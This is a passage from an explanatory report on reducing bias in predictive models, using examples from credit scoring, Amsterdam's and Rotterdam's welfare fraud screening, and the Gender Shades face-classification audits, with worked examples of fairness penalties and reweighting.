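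The error rates are less certain than the approval rates. About 45% of the applicants in the training data had no recorded outcome, mainly because lenders had refused them, so nobody knows how many would have defaulted. Blattner and Spiess report that wrongful refusals of minority applicants fell by 6, 9 and 23 points. A fall is plausible, but the exact sizes are doubtful, since the last figure is larger than the starting rate of about 20%.

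The researchers also tested the models on a second set of applicants from areas with more Black and Hispanic households, which raised the minority share from about 20% to 28% and widened the gap in default rates to 15 points. Every model was less accurate and more unequal on these applicants, but the fairer versions kept their advantage over the originals. Repeating the search on the new data produced little further improvement.

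### Adding the gap to the training objective

The research team's own search used a fairness constraint in the form of a penalty. Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest prediction error, L(f). The penalised version looks for the model that minimises

L(f) + λ × D(f)

where D(f) is the disparity, here a version of the standardised mean difference, and λ is a number that sets how much the disparity counts. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the training process accepts more error in exchange for a smaller gap.

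A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the whole disparity comes from one useful feature, and that training can scale the model's reliance on it, w, from 0 to 1. The gap is proportional to w. The model is most accurate at w = 1, and reducing w adds an error of (1 − w)². Training then minimises

(1 − w)² + λw

At the minimum, a small decrease in w increases the error by as much as it reduces the penalty, so 2(1 − w) = λ, or w = 1 − λ/2. Each value of λ gives a different model.

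| λ | Reliance on the feature (w) | Gap remaining | Added error, compared with closing the gap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a short conference paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe the result as a menu of models. In the table, removing the first quarter of the gap reduces performance only a little, but removing the last quarter reduces it a lot. The real menus also showed a large loss when nearly all of the disparity was removed. One search produced a logistic model with an adverse impact ratio close to 1, but its AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.82 for the original. More moderate choices raised the ratio by about 10 points and lowered the AUC by about 2.5 points.

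A fairness penalty can reduce a disparity when deleting features does not, because it lets training adjust hundreds of features slightly, without anyone first identifying which ones cause the disparity. A list of the top ten features turned out to be a poor guide to repairing the model, though a lender may still want to inspect the model for features that are legally risky or would be embarrassing in public.

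The choice of disparity measure, D, also matters. Each automated search seems to have done best on the measure it was designed to improve, and no search was best on every model and measure. Someone must still choose among the resulting models, and Blattner and Spiess note that fair-lending law offers little explicit guidance on how much accuracy a lender should give up.

The penalty requires data on race during training, although the finished model can score applicants without it. Some lenders worry that even using race data in training counts as disparate treatment, the legal term for treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute. One of the three searches avoided this problem by trying many combinations of features and settings without any data on race. A separate compliance team could then compare the resulting models for fairness. When the researchers withheld race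 data for the new population, the searches had to rely on predictions of race, and achieving the same improvement in fairness lowered AUC by a further one to two points.

### A digital lender where reweighting worked

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a different result on reweighting. The data were 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, and 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. The models excluded sensitive attributes. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for what Alcarva calls a marginalised "ethno-socioeconomic" subgroup. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second one that predicts group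 membership, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

Blattner and Spiess suspect that reweighting failed in their study because the company supplied only four distinct weights. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the standard method, usually called "reweighing" as in Alcarva's study, also uses four weights when there are two groups and two outcomes, one for each combination. The values of the weights may have been poorly chosen, though, and one company's single attempt is weak evidence against reweighting in general.

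The difference between the two sets of features may matter more. Reweighting does not give a model information about group membership, so it can lower one group's predicted risk relative to another's only if the features distinguish the groups. The FinRegLab models had no access to the names and addresses from which the researchers inferred race, or to estimates of income. The digital lender's subgroup is partly socio-economic, and loan applications may reveal socio-economic status much more directly. Similarly, Ceccon and colleagues found that flipped labels did more damage where proxies were strong. If this explanation is right, reweighting works through the same proxies that cause the disparity, and will do little where they are weak. Testing it would require measuring how well each set of features predicts group membership.

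The ratios are also hard to compare across the two studies because they depend on the cut-off. The FinRegLab models reached a ratio of about 0.8 without any correction when the researchers approved applicants with predicted risks of up to 30 or 40%. A lender that approves most people has less room for a gap between groups. The digital lender's models also started with worse ratios, which left more to correct.

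The studies' results also differed on complexity, as the more complex models were fairer in the American data but less fair in the European data. The effect of complexity on a disparity seems to depend on which features the model gains access to and what it learns from them, so a lender has to measure the disparity for each model.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

For American lenders, looking for a fairer model has been part of the legal test in disparate-impact claims. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with a less discriminatory effect. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative.

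Courts have rarely reached the third step, so there is little case law on what counts as an adequate search. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turn the search into a mathematical problem with a definite answer. They start from the lender's profit. Suppose a lender earns R in interest if a borrower repays and loses L if the borrower defaults. A loan to an applicant with a chance p of repaying earns pR − (1 − p)L on average, so it is profitable when p is above L/(L + R). The bank in the opening example approved applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, which would make sense if it lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan.

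It follows that an alternative model cannot reduce profit if it refuses no more of the people who would repay and approves no more of the people who would default. Equal overall accuracy would be too weak a requirement, because a model could keep its accuracy while swapping cheap errors for expensive ones. With f₀ as the lender's current model, the search is therefore to

minimise D(f)

subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀)

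FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. This version sets fixed limits on error and minimises the gap within them, rather than trading error against fairness as the penalised objective does.

Failing to find a fairer model does not normally prove that none exists. Most training methods replace the count of errors with a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise, so they can miss a good model. Gillis and colleagues count the errors exactly and search all linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. There are too many to test one by one, so the software divides them into regions and calculates, for each region, a gap that no model inside it could go below. If that gap is no smaller than the best one already found, the software discards the region; otherwise it divides the region further. When no regions are left, the best model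 found is provably the least discriminatory linear model. The search can also prove that no linear model satisfies the limits.

The researchers ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of original model and three scenarios, including a change in the repayment rate. They found a linear model with a smaller gap in all 18, and the improvement persisted on new data in 15. The software finished its proof within an hour in 14 cases. In a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, the false negative rates for people with short credit histories and for other applicants differed by 13.9 percentage points under a logistic regression. The search reduced this difference to 3.3 points without raising either error rate.

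The proofs of non-existence cover only linear models, the features in the dataset, and the applicants in it. A lender could honestly produce such a proof even if a different type of model, or a model with one more feature, would have been fairer. The proofs can also rest on small differences. In a German dataset of 1,000 loans, the researchers concluded that no linear model could replace a more complex one without exceeding its error rates. But in one scenario the best linear model approved 49.2% of defaulters instead of 47.5%, a difference of about one person in the audit sample.

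The fairest models from FinRegLab's automated searches would fail the strict limits set by Gillis and colleagues because they approved more people who would default. They would qualify only if a court accepted a small loss of accuracy as compatible with the lender's business need. The audits suggest that some lenders could reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, but the larger gains in minority approvals in the FinRegLab study required some loss.

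### Federal policy since 2025

In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all types of credit, also allows them. Regulators and lower courts had long assumed it does, and by 2024 regulators were telling lenders they had a duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

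Federal policy then reversed in April 2025, when an executive order told agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact rules. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* describes the rollback as complete by June 2026, when the bureau also withdrew its advice on special credit programmes for underserved communities. But on 24 June, Lee's (2026) *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* still described the revised rule as upcoming, so it had probably not yet taken effect. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's (2026) *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

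*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on 29 October 2026 over the new rule, which removes or narrows three protections in Regulation B. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

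Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages, but it is now much less certain whether they can do so over credit cards and other consumer loans. Disparate treatment remains illegal for all these loans. Lenders therefore face less federal pressure than in 2024 to use race data to train fairer models, but they still risk being accused of discrimination for the training itself.

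## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: reweighting the training data

Reweighting had almost no effect in the FinRegLab credit study and a large effect at the European digital lender, but both tests used past records. Amsterdam used reweighting on a model that later screened real applicants. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. The national government was then facing a scandal because it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefits fraud.

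The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials investigating welfare applicants can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and that payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

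The city also let Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, check its work. It gave the journalists the model and code. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests on that data itself.

### How to read an explainable boosting machine

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the developers avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

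The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that *InterpretML* (2019) presents as readable but about as accurate as more opaque methods. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that converts one feature's value into points. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then turns the total, s, into a probability. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains how training builds the curves. The software fits a small decision tree that can use only the first feature, then one that can use only the second, and so on, with each tree reducing the error that remains. It repeats this cycle many times. Each feature's curve is the sum of its trees.

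Developers can also allow a few pairs of features to interact. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) notes that a heat map can display each pair, and that developers usually centre each curve so its average over the population is zero. A positive value then means the feature raises the applicant's score relative to the average.

Suppose the constant is zero and an applicant gets +0.30 for assets, +0.15 for having several addresses, −0.10 for previous benefits and nothing for the rest. The total is 0.35, which converts to a score of 0.59, so the model flags the application. Without the points for addresses, the total would be 0.20 and the score 0.55, just below the cut-off. Unlike SHAP, this calculation doesn't require choosing how to fill in unknown features, because the model itself calculates the score by adding these contributions.

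This openness let the city present the variables to a council representing welfare recipients. Its members objected to year of birth, and the developers removed it. But the curves do not show whether migrants tend to have more addresses than other applicants. The city discovered its model's bias by counting wrongful flags in each group, which required data on nationality and sex that the model never used.

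### Four ways to count wrongful flags

Lighthouse Reports published four rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model. Together, these rates determine each group's confusion table, shown here per 1,000 applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |

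| Measure | Definition | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged, out of everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The measures can give different results because the recorded share of applications that deserved investigation was 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. The model flagged many more non-Dutch applicants, and a larger proportion of those flags were correct, but it still wrongly flagged more of them than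 Dutch applicants in total.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that investigating someone without cause does harm, so each group should bear an equal part of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

That choice has a weakness when the groups' base rates differ. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the fraction of the group that did not need investigating, and that fraction was smaller for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered their false positive share to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not. The two measures are nearly equal when few applications in any group have problems, as the city expected in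 practice.

It is unclear which applicants these figures describe. Base rates of 47% and 60% fit the training and test data, where more than half the cases were positive, and look far too high for ordinary applicants, of whom caseworkers flagged only about 7%. But the ratio of the two false positive shares is 1.29, which matches the 30% difference that Lighthouse Reports gives for a later trial on recent applications. The figures show how the errors compared between groups, but they are not a reliable measure of an ordinary applicant's chance of being flagged.

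That later trial, the "pre-pilot", used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Those errors were biased in the opposite direction, with more wrongful investigations of women and Dutch nationals.

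### The reweighting formula

The team reweighted the past investigations by nationality only. It gave more weight to justified investigations of people with a Western nationality and less weight to justified investigations of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for unjustified investigations.

These are the directions given by a standard formula from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. For a record from group s with outcome c, the weight is

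w(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, 800 of people with a Western nationality and 200 of people with a non-Western nationality. Investigators found problems in 400 of the 800 cases (50%) and 140 of the 200 (70%), or 54% overall.

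| | Actual records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 400 | 432 | 1.08 |
| Western, no problem | 400 | 368 | 0.92 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 140 | 108 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 60 | 92 | 1.53 |

After weighting, 54% of each group's cases count as positive. The smaller group's weights are further from 1 because the larger group mostly determines the overall rate.

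In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) work out how reweighting changes predictions. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, the weights shift each person's log-odds by the overall log-odds minus their group's. In the example, that is −0.69 for the non-Western group and +0.16 for the Western group. A non-Western applicant's score drops from 0.65 to 0.48, so they are no longer flagged for investigation, while a Western applicant's score rises from 0.53 to 0.57, so they are flagged. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so any such shift had to come through proxies among its 15 features, and its size is harder to predict.

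The formula therefore pushes a model towards flagging equal shares of each group, but the city had chosen a different measure. In Amsterdam the gaps on both measures disadvantaged the same people, so narrowing one was likely to narrow the other. But if the groups really differ, reweighting can make a model miss more cases in the group with the higher rate. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 medical datasets in which a minority group had a higher rate of illness than the majority, 13.5% compared with 10%. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in missed cases.

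In medicine, missing a case can harm the patient, but a fraud check burdens the people it flags. The same shift would move that burden onto the group with the lower recorded rate. Whether this is unjust depends on whether the records are accurate. If Amsterdam's caseworkers had too readily judged non-Western applicants' files suspect, lowering those applicants' scores would correct an error. If the records were accurate, the shift would subject more Western applicants to unnecessary investigations.

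### Equal before the pilot, reversed during it

Reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between parents and other applicants widened. The gap in the false discovery rate also grew substantially, which is expected when a model flags weaker cases in the group where its flags were already less reliable. In internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

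The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also increased the number of investigations, while the chance that an investigation would uncover a problem barely changed.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with. The city's description of the pilot in the Algorithm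 Register's *Researchworthiness* entry states that an enforcement officer checked each flagged application before any full investigation began, which may partly explain the disagreement. That check would reveal wrongful flags but not which applications caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

### Possible causes of the reversal

The training data contained a far higher proportion of positive cases than the city would see in practice. A score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case is positive in a population where half the cases are. If only 7% of applications were positive and nothing else differed, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. The real mismatch was probably smaller, since about the same proportion of flags proved justified in the pilot as under the caseworkers. The mismatch still suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations.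 Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off.

But a low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The pre-pilot also used ordinary applications, and the first model's errors in that test mainly affected non-Dutch applicants and men.

Overcorrection better explains the reversal by nationality. The weights reflected the gap between groups in past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. If the gap was smaller among all applicants, weights large enough to offset the gap in the training data would overcorrect in practice. But the city did not reweight by sex, and with the same model, men still fared worse after the reweighting while women fared worse in the pilot, so something other than the weights must have contributed.

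One possible explanation is that the applicants had changed. The pilot took place more than a year after the last pre-pilot application, and distribution shift can undo a fairness correction, as also happens when chest X-ray models are used at new hospitals. Another is that officials judged applications differently during the pilot. The city admitted that deciding whether an application deserved investigation was partly subjective, and a flag counts as wrongful only if an official decides that it was. The pilot's wrongful flags fell on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly investigated more often. Officials who cleared these groups more readily could have produced both patterns.

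Chance is also hard to rule out. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. That would be only about 18 more women than men, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would appear only about one time in 30. The evaluation's verdict of "inconclusive" is therefore reasonable, but it also means the pilot did not show that the model was fair.

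Running the original, unweighted model on the pilot applications would help separate these explanations. If that model also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, the weights would not be the main cause. A full test would also require investigating a random sample of the applications that neither model flagged.

### Must a gain on one measure worsen another?

When base rates differ between groups, the incompatibility result rules out equality on all the fairness measures at once for an imperfect model, but it allows every gap to shrink. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the mathematics when it compares the choice between measures to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

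To illustrate this with the published figures, suppose that in each group a better model correctly flagged 60% of the applications that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 80 people per 1,000.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18 points | 8 points |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 5 points |
| False positive share | 4 points | 0 points |
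| False discovery rate | 6 points | 4 points |

All four gaps shrink, although three remain. They shrink because the model makes fewer mistakes, which better features or more reliable labels might make possible. Reweighting adds no information, so it mostly redistributes a model's mistakes, which makes trade-offs like Amsterdam's much more likely. The worse result for parents was likewise a side effect of this correction, but no theorem requires a gain for one group to harm another.

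### The city and the welfare recipients' council

Amsterdam's officials saw Smart Check as a way to spare people unnecessary investigations. The city projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year. Development cost about €500,000, and advice from the consulting firm Deloitte cost another €35,000. After the pilot, the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023.

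The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed the model from the start. In March 2022, after three meetings with the developers, it called for the experiment to end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the lack of democratic control. The city took its advice on individual variables but not on whether to build the model.

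Equalising error rates would not have resolved these objections. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, likewise argued that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, for example, worse off without anyone noticing. He suggested the city instead look for people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The council's distrust appears to be common. In research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics, people who depend on benefits were the most sceptical of automated decisions about them.

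The bias remained after the project ended because the city returned to caseworkers whose errors, by its own analysis, affected women and Dutch nationals more. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described the return to caseworkers as a decision in its own right. The council's members said they had always thought the old process was discriminatory.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

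Rotterdam used a much less readable model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model had 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file, the source code and the training data, which the city had accidentally left in a set of charts. With these, its journalists ran the model on two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be among the highest-risk tenth. In the original data, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing everyone from a man to a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02, so other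 features had partly offset the effect of sex.

The result was different for parents. They were 1.7 times over-represented in the high-risk group, but when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the disparity therefore came from features that tend to accompany parenthood. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor had a larger effect, making a high-risk score 2.2 times as likely. Language is a strong proxy for ethnicity.

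Rotterdam's code included a script that checked for disparities by sex, age, district and relationship status, but not language. The city confirmed that it had never used the script, but said that other internal tests had found similar bias and that it had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021. With access to the model, the journalists could see which features raised people's scores, but not whether the higher scores were accurate. They had no records of who had broken the rules, so they could not calculate error rates for each group as they later did in Amsterdam.

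Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, tried several corrections on a similar model trained on synthetic data. Reweighting reduced the disparities, but small changes in the weights could alter the results substantially. The data contained no fraud outcomes, so Versluis could not measure how the corrections affected accuracy.

Reweighting could not have fixed the shortage of young people in the original training data. Age influenced the score more than any other feature, and younger people received higher scores, yet the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Rotterdam could have given each of the 52 people 17 times the weight, but this would have added no information about other young recipients.

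## Face analysis software: retraining on more diverse photographs

Reweighting could not make up for the young people missing from Rotterdam's data. The alternative is to collect new records, as several companies did in 2018 for software that classifies photographed faces as male or female. Outside researchers had shown how often the software failed on women with darker skin.

One of those researchers was Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee that face analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

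### An audit of outputs alone

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The companies did not disclose their training data, and the researchers could not see which features the software used. They submitted photographs as any customer could and counted the errors in each group.

Such an audit needs test photographs of enough people from every group. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% of those in Adience, a benchmark for classifying sex and age. The researchers therefore built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers classed the three darkest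 types as "darker". They grouped people by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones.

| Share misclassified, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

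(The paper defines these error rates as one minus precision, but the numbers only fit together if they are the share of each group that the software got wrong.)

A company that reported only the last column could have advertised around 90% accuracy. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but 61% to 72% of the errors. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that for women with the darkest skin type, two of the three services were wrong about 47% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing.

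Photograph quality was another possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this using the South African portraits, which matched the European ones in resolution and included people of many skin tones. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and none of the other South African subjects. The comparison group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but the pattern was the same for all three companies.

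The audit could not show why the software failed. Dark skin alone is a poor explanation, because Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin type may go along with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training photographs. The cut-off between the labels "male" and "female" may also have mattered. Face++ labelled a third of darker-skinned women as men and almost no darker-skinned men as women, so a different cut-off might have removed some errors without new photographs. Customers could not test this, because the services did not let them change the cut-off.

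### The re-audit

The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
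| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

The gap narrowed at all three named companies because results improved for darker-skinned women, the group that had fared worst. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly. Microsoft still misclassified about four of the 271 darker-skinned women, and IBM about one in six.

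The publicity may not have caused the improvements. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 was about as high as those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier, which suggests that companies improved only after being audited. But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. The audit may have influenced IBM's priorities, but the work apparently began before IBM received the results.

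The re-audit's figures also leave out photographs in which the software found no face, the failure that had led Buolamwini to investigate. And the companies could have tuned their software to portraits like those in the benchmark. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared it, but the original paper gave enough detail to rebuild it, and IBM did so. On its own version, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the re-audit. Most of the difference seems to come from IBM counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

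### Was it the new photographs?

The companies attributed much of the improvement to data, but they changed other things at the same time. Puri said that IBM's new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different underlying neural network. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test datasets, begun collecting new data focused on skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier itself. Megvii appears to have published no explanation in English.

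Separating these effects would require comparing four models: the old network trained on the old photographs, the old network trained on the new ones, and the new network trained on each set. No company published such a comparison. Combined changes that included new data worked very well for two companies and moderately well for the third, but how much the photographs contributed is unknown. IBM, the only company to say how many new images it used, ended up with the highest error rate of the three.

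Still, the photographs probably mattered. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research in which face recognition systems from Western countries worked better on Western faces, and systems from Asian countries worked better on Asian faces. Differences in training data are the natural explanation, although face recognition is a different task.

### Why extra examples help a rare group

A model's error usually falls as it learns from more examples, quickly at first and then more slowly. A plot of this relationship is called a learning curve. Suppose that the error rate for a group depends on n, the number of different people from that group in the training data, as follows:

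error = 1% + 300%/√n

The first term is the error that would remain no matter how many photographs the developer collected. If the data include 10,000 people from group A and 400 from group B, the error rates are 4% for group A and 16% for group B.

| People from group B | Error rate for group B |
|---|---|
| 400 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 8.5% |
| 6,400 | 4.75% |
| 10,000 | 4% |

Adding 1,200 people from group B cuts its error rate by 7.5 points, while adding the same number from group A would cut A's error rate by less than 0.2 points, so a collection budget is better spent on the rare group. But each further halving of the second term takes four times as many people, so closing the last part of the gap requires many more people.

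Real groups are less separate than this. Much of what a model learns about noses and jaws comes from photographs of all groups, so group B also benefits from group A's photographs. That may be why Ceccon and colleagues found that removing a group from the training data often did little damage.

Retraining on more photographs cannot fix errors caused by consistently wrong labels. Suppose the people labelling group B's photographs marked short-haired women as men, mislabelling 10% of the group. A model trained on 10,000 such photographs would match the labels 96% of the time, but its true error rate would be about 13%, and even unlimited data would not bring it below about 11%. If the test photographs had the same faulty labels, the developer would measure an error rate of 4% and see no problem. Random labelling mistakes do less harm because a model can average them out over many examples,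 which it cannot do with mistakes that follow a visible pattern.

More data also do not correct a wrong target, such as the health-risk score's use of cost. Sex classification has a similar problem. The three companies did not say whether their software was meant to identify biological sex or gender identity, and it offered only two answers. Adding photographs of transgender people would not help a developer who had not decided how the software should classify them.

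### Choosing whose data to collect

A group can also have a high error rate because its members differ from one another more than members of other groups do, so the model needs more examples of them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check for this before paying to collect a large dataset. It uses AEquity, the same metric that was used to distinguish cost from illness as targets for the health-risk score. The method has four steps.

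1. The developer takes a small sample with equal numbers from each group and converts each record into the internal features of the model they plan to use.
2. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on progressively larger parts of the sample.
3. They fit a curve to the reconstruction error and use its curvature to estimate how many records learning requires. The scale is logarithmic, so a value one point higher means twice as many records.
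4. They do this for each group separately and for the groups combined.

If the combined sample is no harder to learn than the separate groups, the groups have enough in common that the developer should collect data evenly from all of them. If combining the groups makes learning harder, the developer should concentrate on the group with the higher value. If the groups' values differ sharply for the same label, the label may mean different things in each group, and the developer should consider a different label.

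Gulamali and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, using models that detect nine conditions. They started with 1,024 images, half from Black patients and half from white patients, then used the metric to decide how to expand the training data to 30,000 images. The gap in AUC between the two groups shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the condition. The table shows four of the nine conditions.

| Condition | AUC, white patients | AUC, Black patients | Reduction in gap |
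|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 91% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 49% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 60% |
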